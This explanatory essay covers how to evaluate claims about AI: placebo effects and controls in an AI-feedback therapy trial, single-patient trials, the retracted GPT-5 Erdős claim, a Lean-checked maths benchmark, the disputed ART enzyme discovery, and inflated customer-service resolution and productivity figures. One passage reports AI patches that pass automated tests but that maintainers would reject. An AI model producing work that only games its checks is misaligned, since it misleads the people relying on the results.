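A patient may also feel better because of a placebo effect, which can come from the care surrounding a treatment as well as from expecting relief. In a nocebo effect, expecting harm makes a patient feel worse. Blease (2025), in *Placebo, Nocebo, and Machine Learning*, notes that placebo effects are strongest for symptoms such as pain, depression and anxiety. She argues that chatbots could strengthen placebo effects because they write quickly, confidently and with apparent sympathy, but acknowledges that direct evidence is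 lacking.

Although a dog doesn't know that it has had a personalised vaccine, its owner does, and his hopes can affect how energetic the dog seems to him. Conyngham described Rosie jumping a fence to chase a rabbit six weeks after treatment. This was a good sign, but an owner notices such things more when he is looking for them. Measurements of her tumours are better evidence, especially if the person measuring doesn't know which treatment she had.

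Finally, people whom the advice did not help mostly don't report it. Suppose 2,000 people try a chatbot's useless advice for the same illness, and 2% of them, or 40 people, would have improved anyway. If half of those 40 post about it, but only one in 200 of the other 1,960 does, there will be about 20 stories of success and 10 of failure. A reader who sees them all will think that the advice works two times out of three. Journalists will probably make the imbalance worse, because failures are less newsworthy.

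Dawn quotes Patrick Heizer, who researches cell and gene therapy, describing a cancer experiment of his own in which all the untreated and control animals had to be put down, while the treated ones seemed unaffected. That is far stronger evidence than one dog with two treatments, but Heizer still said he was a long way from proving that his therapy works.

These doubts do not show that the vaccine failed. Rosie was not cured, but some of her tumours shrank after she received two treatments, either of which could have been responsible.

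### A trial of AI feedback for social anxiety

A control group solves most of these problems, but what the trial can measure depends on which kind the researchers choose. Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026) used several kinds at once in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*. They gave a nine-week online course to adults whose fear of social situations was severe enough to suggest a disorder. The course used cognitive behavioural therapy, in which people test their anxious beliefs and gradually face what they fear.

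Some groups also received written feedback on their exercises about once a week, from either a human therapist or an OpenAI model. A licensed psychologist reviewed every AI message before sending it but never changed one. The researchers misled some participants about who had written the feedback. The participants had agreed beforehand that this might happen and could find out the truth at the end.

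| Who wrote the feedback | What participants were told | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 44 |
| Human | Human | 45 |
| AI | Human | 44 |
| Human | AI | 43 |
| Nobody (self-help) | No feedback | 44 |
| Nobody (waiting list) | Course available after nine weeks | 43 |

This design separates the quality of the AI's feedback from the patient's opinion of AI. If the researchers had told everyone the truth, people who got AI feedback might have done worse only because they expected little from it.

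The participants rated their anxiety on a scale from 0 to 68, where lower is better. They started at about 40. These were the differences at the end of the course:

| Comparison | Difference in anxiety score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who took the course, compared with the waiting list | 13.64 lower | 17.96 lower to 9.31 lower |
| Any feedback, compared with self-help | 0.96 higher | 4.69 lower to 6.60 higher |
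| AI feedback, compared with human feedback | 1.15 higher | 3.62 lower to 5.91 higher |
| Told "AI", compared with told "human" | 0.73 lower | 5.52 lower to 4.06 higher |

A confidence interval gives the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. If it includes both lower and higher scores, the trial can't show which group did better.

### Why the biggest number is not the AI's

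The first row of the table shows a large effect. Researchers often express such effects as d, the difference divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people's scores vary. Here the standard deviation was 11.07 points:

d = −13.64 / 11.07 = −1.23

A company could correctly report that anxiety fell by 1.23 standard deviations more among people in a trial of AI therapy feedback than among people on a waiting list, but that number would not measure what the AI's feedback added.

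Of the 220 people who took the course, only 88 got feedback from an AI, while another 88 got it from a human and 44 got none. All 220 had the nine modules of explanations and exercises, while the people on the waiting list had nothing. So the −1.23 measures the combined effect of the course, the feedback and any placebo effect of starting treatment. Comparing them with the waiting list does control for the natural course of the illness and regression to the mean, because those also affect people who are waiting.

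To find out what the feedback added, we have to compare people who received it with people who took the same course without it. The second group is called an active control, because it also gets a treatment. People in this self-help group ended up 0.96 points less anxious than people with feedback, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers didn't publish a separate comparison for AI feedback alone. But the AI groups scored slightly worse than the human ones, and we can calculate from the published figures that they ended up roughly 1.5 points more anxious than the self-help group, so these results show no sign that AI feedback helped.

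The feedback may still have helped. The interval includes a drop in anxiety of more than 4 points, which would be worth having. Also, only 20 of the 44 people in the self-help group gave a final score, and the people who stayed may have been those who were doing well by themselves.

Many people in the other groups also left without giving a final score. The researchers had final scores from 96 of the 176 people who got feedback and 37 of the 43 on the waiting list. They used everyone's earlier scores to help make up for the missing ones, which works if earlier scores are a good guide to final ones. As a rough check, if the people who took the course but gave no final score had improved no more than those on the waiting list, the course's average benefit would fall from about 14 points to about 7. That would still be useful, so the finding that the course works seems fairly safe.

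### Was the AI as good as a therapist?

The trial's main purpose was to test whether AI feedback was non-inferior to human feedback, meaning not worse by more than a chosen margin of 3.32 points. To show this, the whole confidence interval for the difference between the two had to lie below that margin. Its upper end was 5.91, so the trial did not establish non-inferiority.

Failing that test does not show that the AI was worse. The researchers had planned to include 480 people but stopped early with 263, which left only about a 50–60% chance of passing. In a further analysis, they estimated a 79% probability that the true difference was within the margin in either direction, a 17% probability that AI feedback was meaningfully worse, and a 4% probability that it was meaningfully better. Among people who had given a final score, AI feedback came out 3.12 points worse, close to the margin,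 but dropouts could distort this analysis more.

Hlynsson and colleagues conclude that people's expectations, rather than its results, may be holding back AI-supported therapy. The trial doesn't support a conclusion that strong. They admit that comparing two kinds of feedback is informative only if feedback helps, and they could not show that it did. Two kinds of feedback that don't help would also perform equally well. The trial also tells us little about chatbots that work without supervision, because a psychologist could always stop a bad message.

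The results are a reason not to dismiss AI feedback in advance. Before the trial, 74% of the people screened rated the treatment as more credible with human feedback, and 14% preferred the AI version. But the people who later got AI feedback improved by 11.6 points on average and did not report significantly more negative effects. If AI feedback does help, many patients would have refused something useful. The same caution applies to the 11.6 points as to the −1.23, because much of the improvement probably came from the course.

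### A sham treatment that seemed personal

In the anxiety trial, whether people thought the feedback came from an AI or a human made no detectable difference. But an experiment on pain suggests that patients' beliefs about a treatment do matter. In *Presenting a sham treatment as personalised increases the placebo effect*, Sandra, Olson and colleagues (2023) tested 85 healthy young adults with a machine that was supposed to relieve pain.

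The machine was a broken electrical stimulator with dials, flashing lights and a hidden device that made it buzz. The current it passed through the skin was too weak to treat anything. Before using it, everyone gave a saliva sample for a supposed genetic test and had electrodes attached to their fingers. The researchers told one group that they would use the results to adjust the machine to each person's genes and physiology, and turned the dials in front of them. They told the other group that the tests checked whether they were eligible to take part.

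An assistant who didn't know which group a person was in then applied painful heat to the person's forearm. At first, the researchers secretly lowered the heat whenever the machine was on, so that it seemed to work. They then kept the heat the same whether the machine was on or off, and asked people to rate their pain from 0 to 100. People in the "personalised" group rated the pain 5.8 points lower with the machine on, while those in the other group rated it 1.4 points lower. Unpleasantness ratings fell by 7.3 and 1.4 points.

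The extra relief was small, between 4 and 6 points out of 100. The result applies only to people who believed the story, because the researchers excluded anyone who brought up the placebo effect. But nothing about the machine was personalized, so only the belief that it was could have produced the extra relief.

### Why the two trials need not conflict

The trial by Sandra and colleagues changed whether people thought the treatment had been fitted to them, while the trial by Hlynsson and colleagues changed whether people thought an AI or a human had written their feedback. That feedback always responded to the person's own exercises, so a patient could find it equally personal whether she was told an AI or a human wrote it.

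The anxiety trial's deception was also weaker. Sandra and colleagues staged medical tests and let people feel the machine working. Hlynsson and colleagues just told participants that a human or an AI had written their feedback, and many weren't convinced. At the end, participants rated who they thought had written it, from 0 (certainly an AI) to 100 (certainly a human). Those told "human" averaged only 46.5, and those told "AI" averaged 26.5. People are probably less affected by a belief they only half hold.

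The personalised story reduced pain by about 0.2 standard deviations more than the ordinary one. In the anxiety trial, the interval for the effect of what people were told runs from about 0.5 standard deviations in one direction to 0.4 in the other, so the researchers could easily have missed an effect as large as the one on pain.

Pain from a few seconds of heat may also respond to expectations more readily than a long-standing fear of other people. But this can't be the whole explanation, because expectations also affected social anxiety in a trial that Hlynsson and colleagues cite. Everyone in the trial took the same antidepressant, but some were told it was a placebo with side effects. Less than a third as many people responded in that group as among the rest.

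A chatbot can easily make generic advice seem personal by mentioning a patient's age, sleep and blood tests before recommending the same exercise that it recommends to everyone. If she feels better because the plan seems made for her, the relief is real, but it doesn't show that the AI's analysis of her data found the right exercise. To test the analysis, researchers would have to give the control group a plan that looks just as personal but doesn't use the patients' data.

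### Running a trial on one patient

Most people can't organise a trial with hundreds of participants, but for some problems a single patient can serve as her own control. Doctors call this an "n-of-1" trial. The woman with back pain, whose chatbot suggested a stretch, could run one.

She begins by writing down what she will measure, what would count as success, and how long the trial will last. For example, she might score her pain from 0 to 10 every evening and decide that an average improvement of 1 point would make the stretch worth doing. If she chooses the measure afterwards, she can usually find something that got better, such as her sleep or her mood.

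Next, she divides ten weeks into five pairs. In each pair, she does the stretch in one week and leaves it out in the other, and tosses a coin to decide which comes first. If she chose the order herself, she might save the stretch for her worst weeks, or do it only when she felt well enough. The coin also prevents a slow recovery from favouring the stretch, as it would if she did the stretch only in the last five weeks.

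Some treatments keep working after a patient stops them. If the stretch loosens her back for a day or two, she should ignore the scores from the first two days of every week. A treatment that wears off more slowly needs longer periods, or a break between them.

Her averages might look like this:

| Pair | Week with the stretch | Week without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 1.5 |
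| 2 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 6.0 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 4.6 | 5.1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 4.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

She had less pain with the stretch in all five pairs. If the stretch made no difference, each pair would have had a 1 in 2 chance of coming out that way, because a coin decided which week was which. The chance of all five doing so is:

(1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3%

So luck is an unlikely explanation. The average difference of 1.2 points also meets the target she set. With only four pairs, the chance would have been 1 in 16. Four successes out of five would not have been convincing, because a useless stretch would do at least that well 19% of the time.

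A good treatment can easily fail such a strict test. Suppose the stretch really helps, but her back varies so much that the week with the stretch is better in only 80% of pairs. The chance of five out of five is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so she would miss a perfect score about two times out of three. She shouldn't reject the chatbot's advice just because one pair went the wrong way. She could plan ten pairs from the start and count the stretch as helpful if its week is better in eight or more. A useless stretch would pass this test about 5% of the time, and hers would pass about 68% of the time.

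### What the patient should compare

The woman knows when she is stretching, so her result may include a placebo effect. If she were testing a tablet, she could avoid this by blinding, which means hiding from the patient which treatment she is getting. A pharmacist could prepare identical capsules, some with the drug and some without, and keep the record of which were which until the trial was over. Stretching can't be hidden from her, but she could ask a friend to write out two different stretches in the same style, label them A and B, and not say which one came from the chatbot.

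Comparing stretching with not stretching shows whether the stretch helps. To find out whether the chatbot chose better than a free leaflet would have, its stretch has to be compared with the leaflet's. If both work equally well, the patient can be grateful for the advice without believing that the AI found something special. Anyone reading a claim about AI and health can check which comparison it rests on.

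### When a single-patient trial is unsafe or impossible

A single-patient trial suits a long-lasting, fairly stable problem and a treatment that acts quickly and wears off quickly. Chronic pain, poor sleep and frequent headaches are good candidates. The trial doesn't suit a cold, which will be over before the second pair of periods with and without treatment, or a problem that flares up twice a year, since most weeks would be free of it either way.

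Leaving a serious illness untreated for the sake of a comparison is dangerous. Someone with chest pain or a spreading infection needs a doctor. Suddenly stopping some medicines, including epilepsy drugs, long-term steroids and many antidepressants, can also cause harm. A patient who wants to test a prescribed drug should plan the trial with the person who prescribed it. If a chatbot's advice is itself unsafe, there is nothing to gain by testing it carefully.

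Other treatments, such as operations, can't be undone, so a patient can't alternate weeks with and without them. A vaccine is meant to change the immune system for longer than a week, so Rosie could not have been her own control even if her cancer had been stable.

Such treatments need to be tested on groups of patients, and researchers have now done this with a vaccine like Rosie's. *These Melanoma Patients Got a Vaccine Made for Their Own Tumors* (Cara, 2026) describes a large trial by the drug companies Merck and Moderna in people with advanced melanoma, another skin cancer. Some patients received a personalised mRNA vaccine together with a standard immunotherapy drug, and others received the drug alone. Two years later, 82% of those who had the vaccine were still free of cancer. That figure alone doesn't show that the vaccine worked, because some people who take only the drug also stay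 well. But the cancer was substantially less likely to have returned in the vaccine group, and the drug can't explain that difference because everyone took it.

Peltan said in March that personalised cancer vaccines had no clear success in large trials, but this result makes that objection out of date. It also makes it more plausible that Rosie's vaccine had some effect. It doesn't prove this, because Rosie was a different species, had a different cancer and received a different vaccine.

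Gamgee is now running a trial that will include 30 dogs, according to 新智元. Thordarson says the trial will test whether vets can deliver such vaccines safely and consistently. If every dog gets the vaccine, the researchers can at least count the dogs that don't improve, which news stories tend to miss. To find out whether the vaccine shrinks tumours, they could give all the dogs a PD-1 drug and add the vaccine for a randomly chosen half.

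## Judging whether an AI solved a research problem

A mathematical problem can't clear up by itself the way back pain can, so judging a proof doesn't require a control group. Disputes about AI and research are more often about whether someone else had already solved the problem and how much of the work the AI did.

Anyone judging a claim that an AI solved a research problem should check separately whether the result is correct, whether it is new, and which part of the work the AI did. Mathematicians check a proof by going through its steps, and scientists check a laboratory finding by examining the data and trying to repeat the experiment. Finding out whether a result is new requires searching earlier work and asking specialists. If a chatbot writes out Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, the proof is correct but about 2,300 years old. The AI's part can be the hardest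 to establish, because research includes choosing a question, learning what is known, having an idea, working it out and testing it, and announcements rarely separate these steps.

### Ten problems that already had solutions

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, catalogues them on a website that lists some as "open".

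In October 2025, a claim about these problems became stronger as people repeated it. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces it to a post that "sounded modest enough". The mathematician Mark Sellke then reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 had identified solutions to ten problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, the OpenAI vice president who later praised Rosie's vaccine, announced solutions to "10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and said all had been open for decades. Other OpenAI researchers made similar claims, according to The Decoder.

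Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that "open" on his website meant only that he personally didn't know of a paper that solved the problem, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025). GPT-5 had found such papers. Weil deleted his post. Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash* reports that OpenAI researchers deleted or revised theirs and acknowledged that the model had located existing work.

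The solutions were apparently correct, since Bloom accepted that the papers solved the problems. But they weren't new. Other mathematicians had written the proofs, and GPT-5 found their papers by searching.

The wording made it easy to mistake that search for a proof. A person can "find a solution" by working it out or by looking it up, and "open" can mean that nobody has solved a problem or only that the list's owner hasn't seen a solution. Sellke's "listed as open" was accurate, but Weil's "previously unsolved" was not. Most readers couldn't have judged ten solutions in number theory, but they could have asked to see one. If they were given a reference to somebody else's paper, they would have known who solved the problem.

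Some of the criticism went too far the other way. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had taken answers from the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". By Bloom's account, GPT-5 found references, and people presented them as new solutions. The search was useful because it found ten solutions that Bloom, who keeps the list, had missed. His oversight also shows that an expert not knowing of a solution is limited evidence that none exists.

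### Two problems out of 68

By 2026, AI systems were solving Erdős problems that really were unsolved. But the problems vary greatly in difficulty, and AI companies disclosed little about how they got their best results. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test meant to address both issues. Bloom chose 68 problems he considered important and hard, all unsolved as of August 2026. Five AI models each got one attempt at every problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours per attempt. The models had no internet access but could use algebra software and a stored collection of mathematics papers.

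GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or about 3%. It disproved problem 74 by finding a counterexample, which cost $218, and proved problem 126 for $247. The other four models solved none.

Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and varying set-ups. Counting every attempt, it solved five problems:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
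| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The last column leaves out the failures, which included 172 attempts at the other 63 problems. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or at least $44,000 for each problem solved. Epoch AI keeps the official score at two because the extra attempts didn't follow the test's fixed rules. Anyone who reports that Astra solved five should also report how many attempts it made.

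### What a machine-checked proof settles

A solution counted only if the model wrote it in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A Lean proof spells out every step, and a program checks that each one follows from the axioms and from results already proved. Epoch AI used a checker called Comparator, which the organisation behind Lean designed to withstand attempts to cheat.

When Lean's checker accepts a proof, the formal statement (the problem as written in Lean) follows from the axioms. Nobody has to trust the model or the company that made it, or spend weeks looking for a gap in a fluent argument. Lean probably has bugs, but Epoch AI expects them to let a false proof through extremely rarely.

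However, the formal statement may not match the original problem. For example, Goldbach's conjecture, a famous unsolved problem, holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone translating it into Lean forgot the words "greater than 2", an AI could immediately disprove the formal statement, because 2 is not the sum of two primes. The checker would correctly accept the disproof, but Goldbach's conjecture would remain unsolved. An extra condition added by mistake could also make a hard theorem easy to prove.

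Google's Formal Conjectures project had already translated 50 of the 68 problems into Lean. Epoch AI had an AI translate the other 18. Those translations passed an initial review, but Epoch's staff are not Lean experts and were still seeking outside reviewers. The disproofs of problems 1 and 74 require an especially careful comparison of the translation with Erdős's wording, because leaving out a condition can make a true statement false.

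The checker also can't show that a solution is new. If GPT-5 had translated the ten published solutions of October 2025 into Lean, all ten could have passed. For novelty, Epoch AI relies on Bloom's judgement that the 68 problems were unsolved. His judgement is stronger evidence here than his list was in 2025, because he picked these problems deliberately and many people had been using AI on Erdős problems since then. An old solution could still turn up, but that is less likely.

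The AI's part is unusually clear in this test. People chose and stated the problems and built the tools, and the model had to produce the proof. Epoch AI has published the code that runs the test, so outsiders can check what help the model got.

Dismissing Astra's results because of Weil's post would therefore be a mistake. That claim failed because existing papers already contained the solutions, and a sceptic can look for such papers again. The episode is a good reason to distrust an announcement that comes without a proof or a literature search, but it doesn't affect whether a particular Lean proof is valid.

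A failed attempt doesn't show that the model couldn't do the mathematics. Earlier in 2026, an OpenAI model resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which thezvi, in *AI #169*, called the first truly impressive mathematical result from an AI. The proof took 18 pages in ordinary language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because the Lean version had to derive a deep result that Lean's library didn't yet contain. A model with a $300 budget could find a proof but run out of money translating it into Lean, so the 3% may understate what Astra can solve.

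### An enzyme system in viruses

Biologists have no equivalent of Lean, and all three checks were harder to apply to a discovery Anthropic announced on 23 September 2026. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Anthropic says its model "autonomously discovered" the system, "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

Anthropic says its scientists asked Claude to search a huge database of DNA sequences for interesting new reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for these enzymes and picked out 20 for a closer look, a job that would take an expert weeks or months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. One agent found an unusual arrangement in viruses that infect bacteria, where the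 gene for one of these enzymes was next to a gene for an unknown protein and a long series of repeated DNA sequences. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

The repeats resemble CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company suspected ART could be "a new gene editing mechanism". Shares in gene-editing companies fell soon afterwards, as Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports.

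The evidence for the pattern is much better than the evidence for gene editing. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, reports laboratory tests in which infecting viruses made large amounts of RNA from the repeats, and this RNA appeared as separate units. That suggests the repeats have a function. But Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points out that the tests don't establish whether the RNA interacts with the enzyme, or what either does for the virus. The work had also not been peer reviewed.

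Outside scientists made the same distinction. Dimitri Perrin of the Queensland University of Technology, whom Salon quotes, called ART "CRISPR-like in its architecture" but saw no evidence that it works like CRISPR. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, found the results very interesting but noted that they don't demonstrate gene editing. In remarks that Anthropic released, Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR editing, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" and said they deserved further study. Anthropic acknowledged that ART's function was unknown, and Amodei called the finding "preliminary" when he spoke to the UN Security Council. People who announced a new CRISPR therefore claimed more than the company had shown.

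### Who found it first?

A 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* had already described part of the system, namely the enzyme in a giant virus called MarsHill and the stretch of DNA beside it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that Anthropic accepted that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, but said Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and the extra protein as features of a larger system.

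Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed that. He said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched it, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). The group had studied the system for years without publishing the work, but Mestre had described the system in his doctoral research, and the group had named it "jumbotrons". In an interview with the Anadolu news agency, published in Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026), he said the two groups had found the same genes in the same viruses.

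If he is right, Anthropic was first to publish but not first to find the system. His complaint is also evidence that the pattern is real, if the two groups found it independently.

The most serious part of the dispute is whether they did. Mestre had used Claude heavily for analyses and for discussing unpublished work, and had shared drafts of his dissertation with it. Extensions also gave it access to project files and messages. He doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work, and says he can't demonstrate that it did. He thinks his group's information may have reached the model through training, but finds it more plausible that the search involved more existing knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" suggests.

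Yoon and colleagues offer some evidence that Claude noticed the pattern for itself. The records of its sessions show it examining the DNA directly and recognising the repeats, and the researchers link this to signals inside the model, Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. But the records can't show whether something in the model's training had made it more likely to find the repeats interesting. Anthropic could search the training data for Mestre's material. It could also rerun the original search with a model trained before he began sharing his work. If that model found ART too, a leak would be an unlikely explanation. If it didn't, the reason might only be that the older model was less capable.

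If Claude had no access to Mestre's work, it picked out something that specialists had thought worth years of study, which would be impressive even if they had found it first. Claude would deserve much less credit if his notes had reached the model.

### How much did people do?

Even if there was no leak, people did a good deal of the work:

| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing to study reverse transcriptases | Anthropic's scientists |
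| Preparing the data | Human experts, according to Mestre |
| Searching the data and picking 20 candidates | Claude, according to Anthropic |
| Noticing the repeats | Claude, according to Anthropic; Mestre says his group already had |
| Laboratory experiments | Anthropic's scientists |
| Working out what the system does | Nobody yet |

Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, noted that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and that the lead author once worked in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared the Nobel Prize for CRISPR. He thinks such agents are very good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field". Gustavo Sudre of King's College London gave Claude more credit because it had to judge for itself what was interesting in the data, which he called "a real shift" from asking an AI to analyse a particular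 dataset. He also warned that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge.

These views are compatible. Experts narrowed the search to a kind of enzyme that was likely to be worth studying, and Claude may still have made the key observation. On present evidence, it would be wrong to say that Claude discovered a new gene editor. It would be closer to what Anthropic has shown to say that, in a search biologists set up, Claude picked out an unusual and unexplained system that nobody had fully described in print.

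The dispute remained unresolved in mid-October, when Sabah reported that Mestre had told Anadolu he couldn't say for certain whether Claude had drawn on his unpublished research. At the end of October, Anthropic still described ART's function as unknown.

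## Auditing an organisation's figures for problems solved by AI

When a company announces that AI solved 65% of its customers' problems last month, it is making thousands of small claims, and nobody examines most of them. Specialists, by contrast, spent weeks arguing over a single enzyme system. The router's owner would have noticed a failed fix the next evening her connection was bad. An organisation can repeat her mistake systematically, because someone decides in advance what counts as solved, software applies that rule to every case, and managers see only the total.

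### When silence counts as success

The clearest examples come from customer service. Intercom sells Fin, an AI agent that answers customers' questions for other businesses. These businesses pay $0.99 for each "resolution", according to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Intercom's billing guide. A customer can confirm a resolution by typing something like "Ok thanks", but Intercom also counts an assumed resolution if the customer "exits the conversation without requesting further assistance". According to Fin's pricing page, 24 hours without a reply from the customer is enough.

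Customers stop replying for many reasons. Someone with a missing parcel might read Fin's answer, decide it is useless and phone the company instead. Sher confirms that if a frustrated customer leaves after getting an answer, Intercom charges for a resolution.

The rules do remove some false resolutions. Intercom doesn't charge if Fin detects the frustration and hands the customer to a person, and Sher advises businesses to set up rules that make this more likely. Intercom also doesn't charge if Fin's last message was a question that the customer never answered. It cancels the charge if the customer comes back for more help, even in a later billing period. As written, though, that rule applies only if the customer returns to the same conversation, so it wouldn't cover the customer who phoned.

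Intercom can charge a business even when a customer asks for a person. The business can set Fin to collect details before it passes a customer on. If the customer sees the request for details and gives up, Intercom still records a resolution.

Fin can also get credit for problems that an employee solved. In a thread on Intercom's customer forum, *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, an Intercom customer objected that he would hardly write to someone in the same chat unless their problem still needed solving. Intercom replied that it had wrongly told an event audience that a reply from a member of staff would cancel the resolution. It bills for a resolution whenever the person got an answer from Fin and didn't ask for more help, even if an employee then replies. Suppose Fin sends the wrong tracking link, and an employee notices and sends the right one before the person complains. The monthly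 figures would still count this as a problem solved by Fin.

Other vendors define a resolution differently. Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents* describes a rule for messaging that requires 72 hours of inactivity and a separate AI evaluation confirming that the reply was relevant. This rule is stricter, but a relevant reply can still fail. Instructions for resetting a password are relevant to someone who is locked out, even if the reset email never arrives. In its older chat window, Zendesk can count a conversation as resolved if the customer clicks on a suggested article and doesn't then ask for a person or say that they still need help. A company's resolution rate could therefore rise or fall sharply when it changes vendors, even if just as many customers get what they need.

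### What is left of a 65% resolution rate

Suppose a shop's AI agent handles 1,000 conversations in a month, and the vendor counts 650 of them as resolved. Customers confirmed 250 of those, and the other 400 ended in silence. The shop contacts a random sample of the silent customers a week later and finds that 30% of them still have the problem. If that share holds for all 400, then 120 of the resolutions were false:

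(250 + 400 × 0.70) / 1,000 = 530 / 1,000 = 53%

The 30% is an estimate. If the shop sampled 100 customers, the true share could plausibly be 9 percentage points higher or lower. The solved rate would then be between about 49% and 57%, still well below 65%.

The calculation also treats all 250 confirmations as accurate. People often type "Ok thanks" before they have tried the advice, for the same reason that the router's owner was satisfied after two minutes. The count could also be too low, because some of the 350 conversations the vendor left out may have ended with a correct answer, for example if the customer asked for a person only to make sure. A careful shop would check a sample of conversations from both groups.

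The next step is to subtract the problems that would have been solved without the AI. Suppose the shop had sent another 1,000 randomly chosen customers to its old help pages, and the same follow-up found that 380 of them solved their problem without talking to staff.

| | Conversations | Share of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor counts as resolved | 650 | 65% |
| Actually solved | 530 | 53% |
| Solved with the old help pages | 380 | 38% |
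| Added by the AI | 150 | 15 points |

The last row is ΔP again, comparing the AI agent with the help pages. The agent helped, but it added 150 solved problems rather than 650.

At Intercom's price of $0.99 per resolution, the 650 counted resolutions would cost $643.50. That is about $1.21 for each problem actually solved, and $4.29 for each problem that the help pages would have left unsolved. Paying $4.29 may still be worthwhile if a conversation with an employee costs $8, but the shop can't make that comparison with the 65% figure.

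The right alternative to compare the AI with depends on the decision. A shop choosing between the AI and its old help pages needs the comparison above. If it is considering replacing staff with the AI, it should send the second group to staff, who might solve 80% of the problems at a much higher cost.

### Do developers know whether AI made them faster?

Software companies rarely have a customer who can say whether a problem is gone, so they often ask their developers. A 2025 trial by METR makes the developers' answers hard to rely on. Experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks and were allowed to use AI on some of them. They believed AI had sped them up, but tasks took longer when they could use it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the slowdown as 19%.

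The developers could not see how long the same task would have taken without AI. METR could estimate this because it had comparable tasks done with and without AI, and it used the developers' forecasts of how long each task would take to adjust for difficulty.

The trial used tools from early 2025, so quoting its 19% figure as a fact about current agents makes the opposite mistake, denying AI credit on old evidence. METR's follow-up work is more useful today. METR had estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete about half of the test tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Many tasks in the trial were about that long, yet AI seemed to slow people down on them. METR suggested that AI systems do better on work that a program can score automatically than on the other work developers ask for. In its later study, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that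 passed the tests, which fits this explanation.

A staff survey can show whether people like working with AI or which tasks they find it useless for, but not how many hours the AI saved.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

Counting work avoids the problem with memory, but it can be unclear what the count means. A study by He and colleagues followed a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The researchers had records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026, and logs of who used AI tools and when.

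The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose 109%, from an average of 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI may not account for all of the increase.

He and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design to estimate how much of the change in output was due to AI. They compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using the tools, then subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose AI use had not changed. If a deadline raises everyone's output by 10% in a month, the subtraction removes that 10%. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. The researchers' main estimate is a 46% gain at the level of use the company had reached by April 2026.

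That is less than half of the raw increase, and even the 46% is uncertain. Other methods gave average gains of 14% to 42%, and the two lowest results were not statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that those two methods understate an effect that grows over time, which seems plausible. They also warn that developers who ship more code will use more AI for that reason alone, so heavy use is partly a result of high output. They are more confident about the direction of the effect than its size.

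In the study by He and colleagues, the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, the opposite of what we would expect if people had met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. The developers therefore probably did produce more code, but these records don't show whether that code solved more problems.

Pull requests that fixed bugs rose 2.6-fold per developer, faster than pull requests overall, but this doesn't show that AI was solving 160% more problems. The researchers had no access to the company's list of reported faults, so they couldn't tell whether the added fixes repaired old bugs or new ones that AI had written. If an agent introduces a fault and repairs it a few days later, the count of bug fixes rises but users are no better off. A rough check was somewhat reassuring, as it found that developers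 were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same project in the two weeks after an AI-written change.

| Measure | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests | How many changes the company accepted | Whether the changes were worth making |
| Merged bug fixes | How many repairs developers attempted and accepted | Whether each fault is gone, and whether AI caused it |
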